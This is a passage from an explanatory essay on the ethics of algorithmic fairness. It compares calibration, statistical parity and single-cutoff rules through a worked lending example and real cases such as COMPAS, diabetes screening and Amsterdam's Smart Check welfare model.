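According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva argues that this criterion is necessary for fairness and that weak calibration is not sufficient. Scores are weakly calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. Suppose the third lender gives everyone with savings a score of 0% and everyone without savings a score of 100%. These scores are weakly calibrated, because the true rates in both groups are 10% for people with savings and 50%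 for people without. But the average score is 25% in A and 50% in B, a difference of 25 points, while the real difference in risk is 10 points.

Full calibration rules this out, since calibrated scores always average to the base rate. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. For example, a lender could give a random half of group A a score of 0 and the rest 40%, and do the same in group B with 0 and 60%. The average scores would match the base rates even though the individual scores were useless. Even base rate tracking conflicts with equal error rates, except in trivial cases.

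The Encyclopedia questions whether Eva's intuition holds everywhere. Airports screen every passenger's bags, even though some are much less likely than others to carry a weapon, and many people regard this equal treatment as fair. But an airport can screen everyone cheaply, whereas a lender that ignores differences in risk may lose a lot of money.

### What one score means for one person

Hedden's argument for calibration depends on the claim that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration can't do this, because every person belongs to many groups.

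In her example, Emily is white, female and 20 years old, and has a risk score of 8 out of 10. The scores are calibrated by race and by age. Among people with an 8, 80% of the white people and 80% of the 20-year-olds have the outcome, but only 67.5% of the women and 70% of the white women aged 20 do. We can't tell from calibration by race which of these figures is Emily's risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and haven't agreed on a solution.

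A developer could check calibration for more groups, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. For any other predictor, someone could define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up everyone's risk directly and wouldn't need the reassurance of calibration.

The third lender's savings model has this problem. Suppose that in both groups, half of the people without savings have always paid their rent on time, and 10% of that half default, compared with 90% of the other half. A score of 50% is then calibrated for A and B, but it is badly wrong for all of these borrowers. A defender of calibration can reply that the lender has to work with the information it has. Hu answers that a lack of information may force the lender to choose a group, but doesn't show that it has chosen well.

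Her argument leaves calibration useful as a check for one kind of error, but undermines the stronger claim that a lender with calibrated scores for A and B has treated each applicant according to their own risk.

### Predictors in an unjust society

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a predictor can itself be unjust, apart from the decisions people make with it. They reject both the idea that a developer's only duty is to make accurate predictions and leave others to deal with the social harms, and the idea that developers should stop worrying about predictors and build a just society.

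On this view, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Researchers and engineers often treat the advantaged group as the normal case, so their work, from camera sensors to medical studies, tends to serve other groups less well, which helps to keep those groups disadvantaged. The wrong is more serious when the poor performance is easier to avoid, its cause is more objectionable, or the organisation behind the model is more powerful.

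Lazar and Stone accept that Hedden's predictor does no wrong, because the difference between the rooms in his example is a statistical accident, with nothing at stake and no history of injustice. But if people played repeatedly for real rewards, and one room's members were already oppressed, the difference would begin to look unfair. Hedden can reply that he was looking for criteria that hold in every possible society. Lazar and Stone's principle depends on facts about a particular society, so it is compatible with that reply, and his example doesn't refute it.

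The savings model performs worse for B. With the cutoff of one in seven, the lender refuses 16% of A's would-be repayers and 36% of B's. The Encyclopedia describes a similar complaint by Grant, who calls it "evidentiary unfairness" when disadvantaged people who would repay have fewer ways to show it. If the lender used the rent records, it would decide correctly for 90% of each group, up from 80% of A and 70% of B. Lazar and Stone's principle therefore favours collecting them, if the cost is reasonable.

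They would be less sympathetic to changing the scores for political ends. Adriaensen and colleagues' method would give people in B without savings a risk of 30%, an estimate of what their risk would be in a fairer world. Lazar and Stone warn that engineers who build their own idea of a just society into a model may bypass the democratic process.

Two other positions give statistics a smaller role. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) argue that relying on algorithms under structural injustice is procedurally unjust because algorithms, on their own, don't capture well enough which cases are relevantly alike. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so critics should study the organisation that uses it. For a loan, this might mean looking at the interest rate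 and how the lender treats borrowers who fall behind.

### What the third lender should do

These views differ most when the lender doesn't yet have the savings data and knows only income and group. With the group column, the lender refuses everyone in B, as before. Without it, the model predicts a 10% risk for all higher earners, and the lender approves 500 people in each group. If the profit on one repaid loan counts as 1, removing the column reduces the lender's profit from 360 to 300.

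Once the lender has data on savings, it can ignore group membership and keep its scores calibrated. But approving the 500 people in B who have no savings would lose the lender 1,250, more than three times the 375 it earns from everyone with savings. The table applies each view to both decisions.

| View | Should the lender use the group column before it has savings data? | What should it do about people in B without savings? |
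|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Probably not, since leaving it out costs little | Count the past injustice in their favour, though the expected losses probably outweigh it |
| Eidelson | Not if the extra loans would weaken the pattern | Approve them only if the benefit to those who repay outweighs the damage from defaults |
| Hedden | Yes, if calibration is impossible without it | Score them at 50%, then treat the loan as a separate moral question |
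| Eva | Yes, or find other data that reveal the ten-point gap | Keep the groups' average scores ten points apart |
| Hu | Calibration between A and B can't settle it | Don't assume that 50% is each person's risk |
| Lazar and Stone | It depends on how one measures performance | Look for data that predict their repayment better |

Hedden's entry in the first column follows from a variant of his example in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in one room has a 10% coin and everyone in the other has a 30% coin. The predictor must then use the room to be calibrated. Hedden calls this a possible dilemma and says he would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration.

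Lazar and Stone's entry is uncertain because the group column makes the scores for B better calibrated but, at this cutoff, reduces the share of correct decisions about B from 64% to 30%. They suggest testing a model at a range of reasonable cutoffs. At a 20% cutoff, for instance, the lender would make the same decisions with or without the column.

Every view in the table gives the lender some reason to collect better data, or at least allows it. With both savings and rent records, the lender would approve 87.5% of A and 75% of B. The other 250 people in B would have an accurate predicted risk of 90%. Hellman points out that discrimination can also make it harder to pay the rent on time, so refusing some of these people would still compound an injustice.

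## Whether unjust differences call for equal selection rates

With savings and rent records, the third lender would approve 87.5% of A and 75% of B. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates, so it would rule out that gap whatever its cause. Parity is popular with developers, partly because it is easy to check. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* describes software toolkits that turn the four-fifths rule into a test, in which the ratio between two groups' selection rates should stay between 80% and 125%. The lender's ratio with the rent records would be 86%, so it would pass regardless of why B has less.

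Hertweck and colleagues ask whether the cause of a group difference should matter, and in particular whether an unjust cause makes parity morally required. They try to find a rule for exactly when to use parity, then look for cases where it fails.

### From measurement error to injustice

They begin with a rule that they reconstruct from Friedler and colleagues, whose argument rests on two technical definitions. A procedure is "fair" if people with similar abilities get similar decisions. It is "non-discriminatory" if the gap between groups is not noticeably larger in the decisions than in their abilities. Applied to hiring, the argument goes like this:

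1. Suppose that two groups are equally able but a test makes one look worse. An employer who follows the scores creates a gap in hiring where there was none in ability, which is discriminatory in this sense. Hiring the same share of each group avoids that.
2. If the groups differ in ability and the test exaggerates the difference, parity no longer guarantees a non-discriminatory result.
3. If the test is accurate, people with similar scores have similar abilities. An employer who insists on parity will have to treat some of them differently, which is unfair in this sense.
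4. So an employer should use parity if and only if the groups are equal in present ability and measurement makes them look unequal.

For the lenders, this rule requires parity in cases 1 and 2, where the groups repay equally often, but not in case 3.

Hertweck and colleagues point out that both definitions, taken literally, are only mathematical, though words like "fair" make the argument sound moral. The definitions also take people's present abilities as given, which someone whose abilities suffered from unjust schooling could reasonably reject. Hertweck and colleagues therefore add the responsibility argument to the rule, but only for unjust influences, because some influences on people's abilities are just. Under the extended rule, an organisation should use parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement error or unjust conditions account for the difference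 between them.

| Situation | First rule | Moral extension |
|---|---|---|
| Cases 1 and 2: B's records are wrong | Parity | Parity |
| Case 3: past discrimination left B with smaller savings | No parity | Parity |
| B saves less because of religious giving | No parity | No parity |
| B saves less because of religious giving, and some of its late-payment marks are false | No parity | Parity |

(The table assumes that A and B have equal potential.)

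Unlike the first rule, the extension gives the third lender a moral reason to care where the gap came from. It also leaves the religious givers' gap alone. But in the last row, a few false marks would commit the lender to removing the whole gap, including the part that comes from free choices. Hertweck and colleagues do allow an organisation to pursue parity only partly and trade it off against other goals, but their rule doesn't tie the size of the correction to the size of the error or injustice.

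### Pollution and a perfect test

Their first counterexample has an unjust difference but no case for parity. A painful congenital disorder drastically shortens life. Pollutants that mothers breathe in during pregnancy raise their children's risk of it, which would otherwise be the same for all children. Job discrimination keeps many mothers in the "green" group poor, so they live near chemical factories, and the disorder is more common among green children than among children in the "orange" group. The moral extension requires parity here, because the groups have equal potential and a clear injustice has made their rates of the disorder differ.

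Doctors have an expensive therapy that cures the disorder but leaves the child with a migraine about once a month. The therapy works only before birth. A harmless examination of the mother predicts with perfect accuracy whether her child will have the disorder, and doctors treat every child predicted to have it and no others.

Suppose the disorder would affect 30 of 1,000 green children and 10 of 1,000 orange ones. To reach parity, doctors could treat 10 children in each group and leave 20 green children with the disorder. They could instead treat 30 in each group and give migraines to 20 orange children who would have been healthy. Treating a number in between would cause some of both harms. None of these options makes any child better off than treating exactly the children who would otherwise develop the disorder.

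Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has even a weak claim against the original policy, because every child already gets the treatment that is best for that child. This is stronger than the utilitarian argument that parity lowers total welfare. Utilitarians sometimes accept making one person worse off to benefit others, but the original policy makes no child worse off for another's sake.

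Real tests are sometimes wrong, and a child whose disorder the test missed would have been better off under some other policy. The claim that nobody can complain therefore holds only if the test is perfectly accurate. A weaker claim holds even if it isn't. Before the outcome is known, every mother has reason to want the therapy if her child's risk is high enough to justify the migraines, and that threshold is the same in both groups.

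In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three new co-authors illustrate this with ordinary predictions, estimating the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. In their sample of about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. At a recommended cutoff of 1.5% risk, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. They could screen 75% of each group by raising the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. But they would then fail to screen Asian patients with a 2% risk, for whom the test is worthwhile, and would screen white patients with a 1.2% risk, for whom it isn't.

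The counterexample does depend on the kind of good the doctors are distributing. The therapy is bad for a healthy child, whereas almost everyone who applies for a loan wants one. Even if a lender could predict every default, some people it refused would still prefer to have the money. The doctors also have enough of the therapy for every child who needs it. If they had only 20 courses, some of these children would go without, and their parents could object to how the doctors chose.

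Hertweck and colleagues reply that many familiar goods are bad for some of the people who get them. A university course can be too demanding for a student, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a worse record. Likewise, a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than if the lender had refused the loan. But the third lender doesn't know who will default. Half of B's applicants without savings would repay, and those applicants have an obvious reason to want a different policy. The counterexample refutes the general rule but doesn't show that parity would be wrong in case 3.

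The green mothers also still have a serious complaint about the factories and the job market, but equal treatment rates would change neither.

### Rescue drones after a flood

In the other counterexample, parity seems right although there has been no injustice. After a flood, an algorithm decides where to send rescue drones so as to save as many people as possible from drowning. The orange group lives mostly in a dense city and the green group mostly in the suburbs, where a drone is much less likely to save someone. The algorithm sends drones to the suburbs only after most of the city is safe, so an orange person is, say, ten times as likely to survive as a green person.

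Everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody deserves to drown because they live in a suburb. Hertweck and colleagues therefore think that people should have the same prospects of rescue whatever their group. They also set up the case so that none of the moral extension's conditions has to hold. The two groups may have been born with different dispositions to live in cities, so their potential isn't equal. Nobody needs to have pressured anyone to live anywhere, and any influence on where people live could be innocent. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows that even a mild preference for neighbours from one's own group can separate two groups over time.

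Hertweck and colleagues admit that this example is less secure than the first. To see why, suppose that 1,000 people are stranded in the city and 1,000 in the suburbs, and that each of 120 drones can save five people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending every drone to the city saves 600 people. To give everyone the same chance, the rescuers would have to send 20 drones to the city and 100 to the suburbs, which saves 100 people in each place. That is 400 fewer people saved in total, a loss that non-utilitarians could also find too great.

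They reply that this conflict is unsurprising, because any independent idea of fairness will sometimes conflict with maximising the total. They recommend a policy between full parity and maximising the total. For instance, with 100 drones in the city and 20 in the suburbs, the rescuers would save 520 people without completely abandoning the suburbs. This is reasonable, but it makes parity one consideration among several, and the example doesn't show how much weight parity should have.

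The example also supports parity between *groups* less than it seems to. The people with a complaint are those in the suburbs, whether green or orange. If half of each group lived there and every drone went to the city, the two groups would have equal rescue rates, but the people in the suburbs would have the same complaint. The intuition is that each person should get a fair chance, and equal rates for the groups are a side effect of that.

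Both examples fit the simpler idea that help should follow need. The green children need the therapy more often, whereas everyone in the flood has an equal need for rescue. Hertweck and colleagues similarly conclude that we should judge a fairness measure by how the decisions distribute benefits and harms, as well as by what caused the difference between the groups.

### Limiting the gap

Instead of requiring equal rates, a regulator could require only that a model not make a real difference bigger. Yeom and Tschantz call the failure to meet this requirement "disparity amplification". If each approval counts as a prediction that the applicant will repay, a lender avoids it when

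|P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)| ≤ |P(repays | A) − P(repays | B)|,

where "repays" refers to true repayment, whatever the records show. In case 2 the true rates are equal, so any gap in approvals is an amplification and only parity will do. In case 3 the true rates are 80% and 70%, so approval rates may differ by up to ten points. The savings model fails, because the lender approves 75% of A and 50% of B. Even with the rent records, the gap is 12.5 points.

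The table shows how the lender could change its decisions if it had only the savings data. As before, a repaid loan earns 1 unit of profit and a default loses 6.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 750 | 500 | 25 points | 375 |
| No amplification, by approving more of B | 750 | 650 | 10 points | 0 |
| No amplification, by refusing more of A | 600 | 500 | 10 points | 330 |
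| Parity, by approving more of B | 750 | 750 | None | −250 |
| Parity, by refusing more of A | 500 | 500 | None | 300 |

Each extra approval in B goes to someone with a 50% risk of default and costs the lender 2.5 on average. Refusing someone in A who has savings costs it only 0.3. A lender satisfying either requirement as cheaply as possible would therefore turn away good applicants in A and lend to nobody new in B. Both requirements allow this, which is a serious problem for anyone who supports them in order to help B.

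Yeom and Tschantz use their idea to explain why people disagree about fairness measures. If the groups really are equal, parity is the only way to avoid amplification. If the records are accurate, equal false positive and false negative rates are enough to avoid it, and a perfect predictor would meet that condition. It isn't enough for repayment rates to be equal across groups among approved applicants and among refused applicants, because a model can achieve this while approving almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

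They also prove that if the groups' true rates differ by d, the accuracy of a model that satisfies parity, averaged over the two groups, is at most 1 − d/2. In case 3 the limit is 95%. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve the 80% of A who will repay. To satisfy parity, it would also have to approve 80% of B, and at least one in eight of those approved from B would default.

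Their test also works when the recorded gap is only partly real. If α is the share of the recorded gap that reflects a true difference, the model passes when its own gap is at most α times the recorded one. In the earlier example where 40 of B's 300 recorded defaults were false, six of the ten recorded points were real, so α is 0.6 and the lender's model may have a gap of up to six points. Setting α too low makes the model less accurate than it could be, and setting it too high may allow amplification. Yeom and Tschantz want social research and public discussion to determine the value.

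Unlike the moral extension, this test is not all-or-nothing, but under it any real difference counts as a justification for unequal selection rates, even one caused by the theft of land. A critic could adapt the test by setting α to the share of the gap that is both real *and* just. In case 3 that share is zero, so the adapted test would again require parity from the lender. It would also require parity in the case of the congenital disorder, where parity harms children without helping any.

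Passing the original test doesn't show that a model is free of discrimination either. If half of each group would repay, a lender could make the right decision about everyone in A and the wrong one about everyone in B while approving 50% of both. Yeom and Tschantz recommend investigating when a model fails the test, because forcing it to pass may remove the difference in selection rates without fixing the cause. Forcing it to pass can also create a new wrong. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had unlawfully discriminated by throwing out the results of a genuine, job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

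### The argument for a single cutoff

Economists and statisticians often object to parity for a different reason. In the 2018 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel consider a court that has to decide which defendants to detain before trial. Suppose that preventing a violent crime is worth b and detaining a defendant costs c. If the defendant's risk of committing such a crime is r, detention is worthwhile when r × b is at least c, or

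r ≥ c / b.

A society that is willing to detain four people to prevent one crime should detain defendants who have at least a 25% chance of committing a crime if released. The best cutoff doesn't depend on the defendant's group. But if a larger share of one group is above it, a single cutoff will produce unequal detention rates. Giving each group its own cutoff equalises the rates with the least loss by this standard, but it usually moves both groups' cutoffs away from 25%.

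Corbett-Davies and Goel work out the cutoffs that would equalise detention rates in the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They write that parity would replace the 25% cutoff with 16% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants, but these two numbers are almost certainly swapped. Black defendants have higher estimated risks in these data, so a lower cutoff for them would widen the gap in detention rates. The next lines also describe the cutoff as too strict for white defendants and too lenient for Black defendants, which fits 31% for Black defendants and 16% for white defendants.

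The 2023 version replaces this example with the diabetes one, in which the higher-risk group gets the higher cutoff, as the argument requires.

With the numbers exchanged, parity would lead the court to detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 28% risk. The white defendant loses his freedom even though society doesn't think the crime this prevents is enough to justify detaining him. Releasing the Black defendant benefits him, but most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so other Black people would face much of the added danger. On these assumptions, parity leaves both communities worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped cause the difference in reoffending, but they deny that this makes the estimates inaccurate or that changing the scores to meet a parity rule would improve policy.

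Parity can take help away from the group it was supposed to protect. The 2023 version applies it to the care-management data that Obermeyer's team released, with places for 2% of patients. If the hospital enrols the patients most likely to have high costs, 205 are Black. Under statistical parity, or a rule that finds high-cost patients equally often in both groups, only about 113 are. Black patients in these data are more likely to have high costs, so they qualify more often than parity allows. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern is reversed, and parity would enrol more Black patients. Whether parity helps a disadvantaged group depends on which group has the higher scores and on whether a high score brings a benefit or a burden.

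### What the argument assumes

If the labels are wrong, a single cutoff for *recorded* risk sets different standards for true risk. In case 2, where the lender wrongly recorded defaults for 12.5% of B's repayers, the lender refuses anyone whose recorded risk is above one in seven, or about 14%. Recorded risk equals true risk for people in A, but for people in B a recorded risk of 14% corresponds to a true risk of only 2%. The lender believes it is treating everyone alike but holds B to a standard seven times as strict. Parity can do better in this case because false labels don't affect the count of approvals.

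Corbett-Davies and Goel would respond by trying to fix the label first, because they treat label bias as one of the main dangers of prediction. It is hard to know how much label bias affects their pretrial figures, because it is unclear which way arrests for violence are biased.

The formula also needs an agreed value for each outcome. Its simplest form assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it, that decisions have no important effects on other people, and that there is enough money or space for everyone who qualifies. The 2018 version acknowledges that each assumption can fail. For example, detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one, and separate lending standards may improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

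Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, gives another reason to doubt that mistakes are equally harmful. Money matters more to people who have little of it, so wrongly refusing a poor applicant does more harm than wrongly refusing a rich one. Ramnarayan also suggests that parity may be closer to fair where past mistreatment explains the difference in base rates, but warns that blindly enforcing it can be unfair to individuals. The best policy also depends on the available options. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) raises the possibility that supervising defendants outside jail would be fairer and more effective than detaining them, in which case the best policy would not use a detention cutoff.

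If the consequences of a decision differ between groups, the best cutoffs may differ too. The 2023 version gives the example of a college that has limited places and wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. Even if members of its admissions committee disagree about how to balance the two, every policy worth considering sets a cutoff for each group. Parity may be among those policies, but even then the committee has no special reason to prefer it to a policy that admits slightly more or slightly fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

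This reply therefore supports separate cutoffs more than it supports parity. A lender can take past injustice seriously by giving more weight to the benefits of lending to B, then work out what that weight implies. B's applicants without savings have a 50% risk of default, so approving them is worthwhile only if a repaid loan does as much good as a default does harm. Since a default costs 6, the total benefit of a repaid loan, to the borrower and everyone else, would have to be six times what the lender earns on it. It would have to be larger still if the default also harmed the borrower.

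## Ways to act on a prediction shaped by injustice

Besides setting a separate cutoff for B, the third lender could train its predictor on a better target, offer high-risk applicants something other than a refusal, help change the conditions behind the gap, or stop predicting. Each response suits some kinds of gap better than others.

| Choice | Where it helps most | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a better target | Wrong or badly chosen labels (case 2) | Collecting the better outcome; sometimes worse predictions of the old one |
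| Change the cutoff | A real difference (case 3), or a label error of known size and pattern | Different decisions for people with the same risk; more mistakes by the old standard |
| Change what follows from a high score | A real difference, though it also limits the harm from errors | Paying for the alternative; some risks remain |
| Change the conditions | A real difference with causes that somebody can still affect | Time, money and the cooperation of other institutions |
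| Stop predicting | Errors that nobody can measure or correct | Losing whatever good the predictions did |

In case 2, the gap disappears once the lender replaces its clerks' labels with outcomes from bank statements. Similarly, the hospital that predicted medical costs could switch to predicting illness. But in case 3, the labels are already correct. Relaxing the cutoff for B lets more people in B get loans, but the lender loses money on those loans, and people in A with the same 50% risk are still refused.

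The lender could instead offer everyone without savings a loan that lets them skip two payments after an emergency. If that cut their risk of default from 50% to 25%, the expected loss on each loan would fall from 2.5 times the profit on a repaid loan to 0.75 times. A charity or a government might be willing to cover the remaining loss.

A public savings scheme could remove the gap itself. If it gave everyone in both groups some savings, and they then defaulted as rarely as people who already have savings, the default rate would be 10% in each group. The lender could then approve all 2,000 applicants, and its profit would rise from 375 to 600. That is an extra 0.3 for each of the 750 people who used to lack savings, so the lender wouldn't fund the scheme unless it was very cheap. A government deciding whether to fund it could also count the benefits to the borrowers.

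### Help instead of detention

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that courts should change how they respond to risk rather than how they calculate it. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. Anyone who predicts crime assumes that old patterns will continue unless somebody intervenes. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will assign them higher risks, whether a computer or a judge makes it.

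She therefore rejects three popular remedies. Leaving out features that correlate with race can't remove the disparity without making the predictions worse. Adjusting the scores to equalise results across races doesn't help much either. She accepts that arrests are a distorted record of offending, but without the true offending rates, she argues, the adjusted scores don't match the data and can't be shown to match reality. Abandoning algorithms leaves prediction to judges, who also rely on the past but do so less precisely and less openly.

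Her case against dropping features is convincing when the label is accurate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem shows that when the label is inaccurate, a model with fewer features can predict the true outcome better. Outside evidence about the label can also justify some adjustments, as blood tests did for undiagnosed diabetes. Such evidence is much harder to get for crime.

Mayson's own proposal depends on whether the data are distorted. If no records fairly represent serious crime, a court has no basis for predicting it, and it shouldn't predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. A risk that nobody can measure without racial distortion can't justify coercion. If the records are fair, the court can use the score, but it should respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible. Support may reduce the person's risk, and it makes a high score less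 of a burden in the meantime.

To see how much the response matters, suppose a tool flags people from two groups, and half of the flagged people in each group would be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would be rearrested | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged | 200 | 500 |
| Flagged, but wouldn't be rearrested | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged, but would be rearrested | 100 | 150 |

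If the court jails everyone the tool flags, it jails 250 people in B and 100 in A who wouldn't have been rearrested. The false positive rate is 42% in B and 12.5% in A. If the court instead offers everyone flagged drug treatment or help finding work, those wrongly flagged may benefit. The harmful mistake is then to miss someone who would be rearrested. The same predictions now disadvantage A, where half of these people get no offer, compared with 37.5% in B.

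This works only if the help is useful and people can refuse it. People in a compulsory programme can be jailed for missing an appointment, and even a voluntary programme can carry a stigma if employers find out who took part. If places are scarce, each false positive also takes a place from someone else. A score for the risk of rearrest may be a poor guide to who would benefit, since some high-risk people wouldn't benefit from job training and some low-risk people would. The court would do better to predict the effect of the help, which requires a trial of the programme or other evidence of how people do with and without it. Support alone is also not enough when a man is likely to attack his partner tonight.

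### Wider reform or no prediction

Green (2021), in *Impossibility of What?*, argues more broadly for looking beyond the score. He distinguishes formal equality, which treats people alike according to their attributes or behaviour at the moment of a decision, from substantive equality, which aims to end social hierarchies. He thinks researchers on algorithmic fairness focus too much on formal equality. In his view, algorithmic injustice often comes from accurate predictions that reproduce inequality, as in case 3, rather than from mistakes about disadvantaged people.

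Green applies this to the dispute over COMPAS, in which some researchers defended its unequal error rates as an unavoidable result of different arrest rates, and others looked for the best trade-off between the competing measures of fairness. Green objects that both responses leave the decision to jail people unchanged. The mathematics proves only that two definitions of fair prediction conflict at a single point of decision, not that a society can't become more equal.

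He proposes instead that reformers first work out which social hierarchies are involved and how the decision makes them worse, then decide which reforms would help, and only then ask whether an algorithm would be useful at all. In case 3, they might find that refusals keep people in B from recovering after an emergency, choose a savings scheme as the remedy, and perhaps use a model to find the people who would benefit from it.

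However, as long as a court jails anyone based on risk, its mistakes will fall unequally on groups with different arrest rates. Jailing fewer people makes that conflict matter less but doesn't resolve it. Green's approach is also more useful to a government than to a single lender, which can't reform the labour market and has applicants waiting for an answer.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, are more sceptical of prediction itself. They use "predictive optimisation" for decision-making systems that use machine learning to predict people's future outcomes. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the systems share flaws that cancel those benefits and that technical changes can't easily fix. They conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer shows how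 it avoids these flaws.

The burden of proof is the reverse of the one Muralidharan and colleagues proposed, under which critics had to justify calling an algorithm biased. In the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues write that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". This argument avoids much of the dispute about theories of justice. If a city buys a system to make fewer and better-aimed investigations and the system doesn't deliver them, the city has reason to drop it, whatever its views on equality.

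Defenders of algorithms reply that human decisions are shaped by the same history. Mayson expects judges' predictions to be just as unequal and harder to inspect. This is a good answer to the claim that removing the software removes the bias, but it doesn't show that the software is better. To show that, institutions would have to compare the two on the same cases, which they rarely do. An institution can also stop predicting and instead check everyone or choose people at random, and the defenders' reply doesn't apply to those options.

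### Amsterdam's welfare applications

Amsterdam did make the comparison, for a model called Smart Check that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the model together, and the city gave them several versions of it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

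Investigators in Amsterdam can demand an applicant's bank records and visit without warning. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to use the model to investigate fewer people and find more real problems. The model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality and age. The developers also tried to avoid features, such as postcodes, that could reveal ethnicity.

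They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers were quicker to apply it to migrants, the label was biased, as in case 2. The training data also lacked outcomes for people nobody had investigated. More than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Part of any gap could also have been real. People who read little Dutch may make more mistakes on a complicated form, and then a clearer form would be a better remedy than a different algorithm.

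The city's main measure of fairness was the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. This can differ a lot from the false positive rate. The figures for the first model were as follows.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those needing no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
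| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row points the other way from the rest, because a flag was more often correct for non-Dutch applicants. The figures also imply that about 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had the label. If the city had equalised its chosen measure at 15%, the model would still have wrongly flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, and only 28% of the Dutch ones. (In the city's ordinary caseload, where few people need investigating, the two measures would be much closer.)

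To test the model before launch, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. The developers then reweighted the training data. Among people with the label, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the opposite among people without it.

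The same kind of reweighting can be applied to the lenders' file. Weights of 1.25 for A's defaulters and 0.83 for B's, with matching weights for repayers, change the recorded default rates from 20% and 30% to 25% for both groups. In case 2, this removes a false gap but makes the estimated risks five points too high. In case 3, it hides a real gap. Reweighting therefore makes sense as a correction only if the city had reason to think that its recorded gap was mostly an error. A city could also defend reweighting as a way to share the burden of investigation, but it should then expect some loss of accuracy.

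Reweighting appeared to work at first. In tests on the earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western nationals nearly vanished, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city claimed in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost every sensitive characteristic. But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

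The city then used the model on real applicants between June and August 2023, and the pattern changed again.

| Who screened the applications | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference by nationality; the gap between men and women remained |
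| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals |

The model also flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a flag. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low, which is easy to understand since over half of the training cases were positive. A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of flags, but the low cutoff doesn't obviously explain why the bias reversed. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. Some of the change could be chance, since the pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications. For instance, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

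In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but the city couldn't rule out that the model was discriminating against real applicants. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam's decision to stop using the model was reasonable, because the model had failed the city's own standards for both fairness and usefulness. But the city went back to predictions by caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

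The city could have chosen people to investigate at random, which would treat groups equally on average. But an advisory council that included benefit recipients estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so roughly 97 of every 100 people investigated at random would have committed no fraud. Until 2007, the city visited every applicant at home, which treated them all alike but intruded on all of them.

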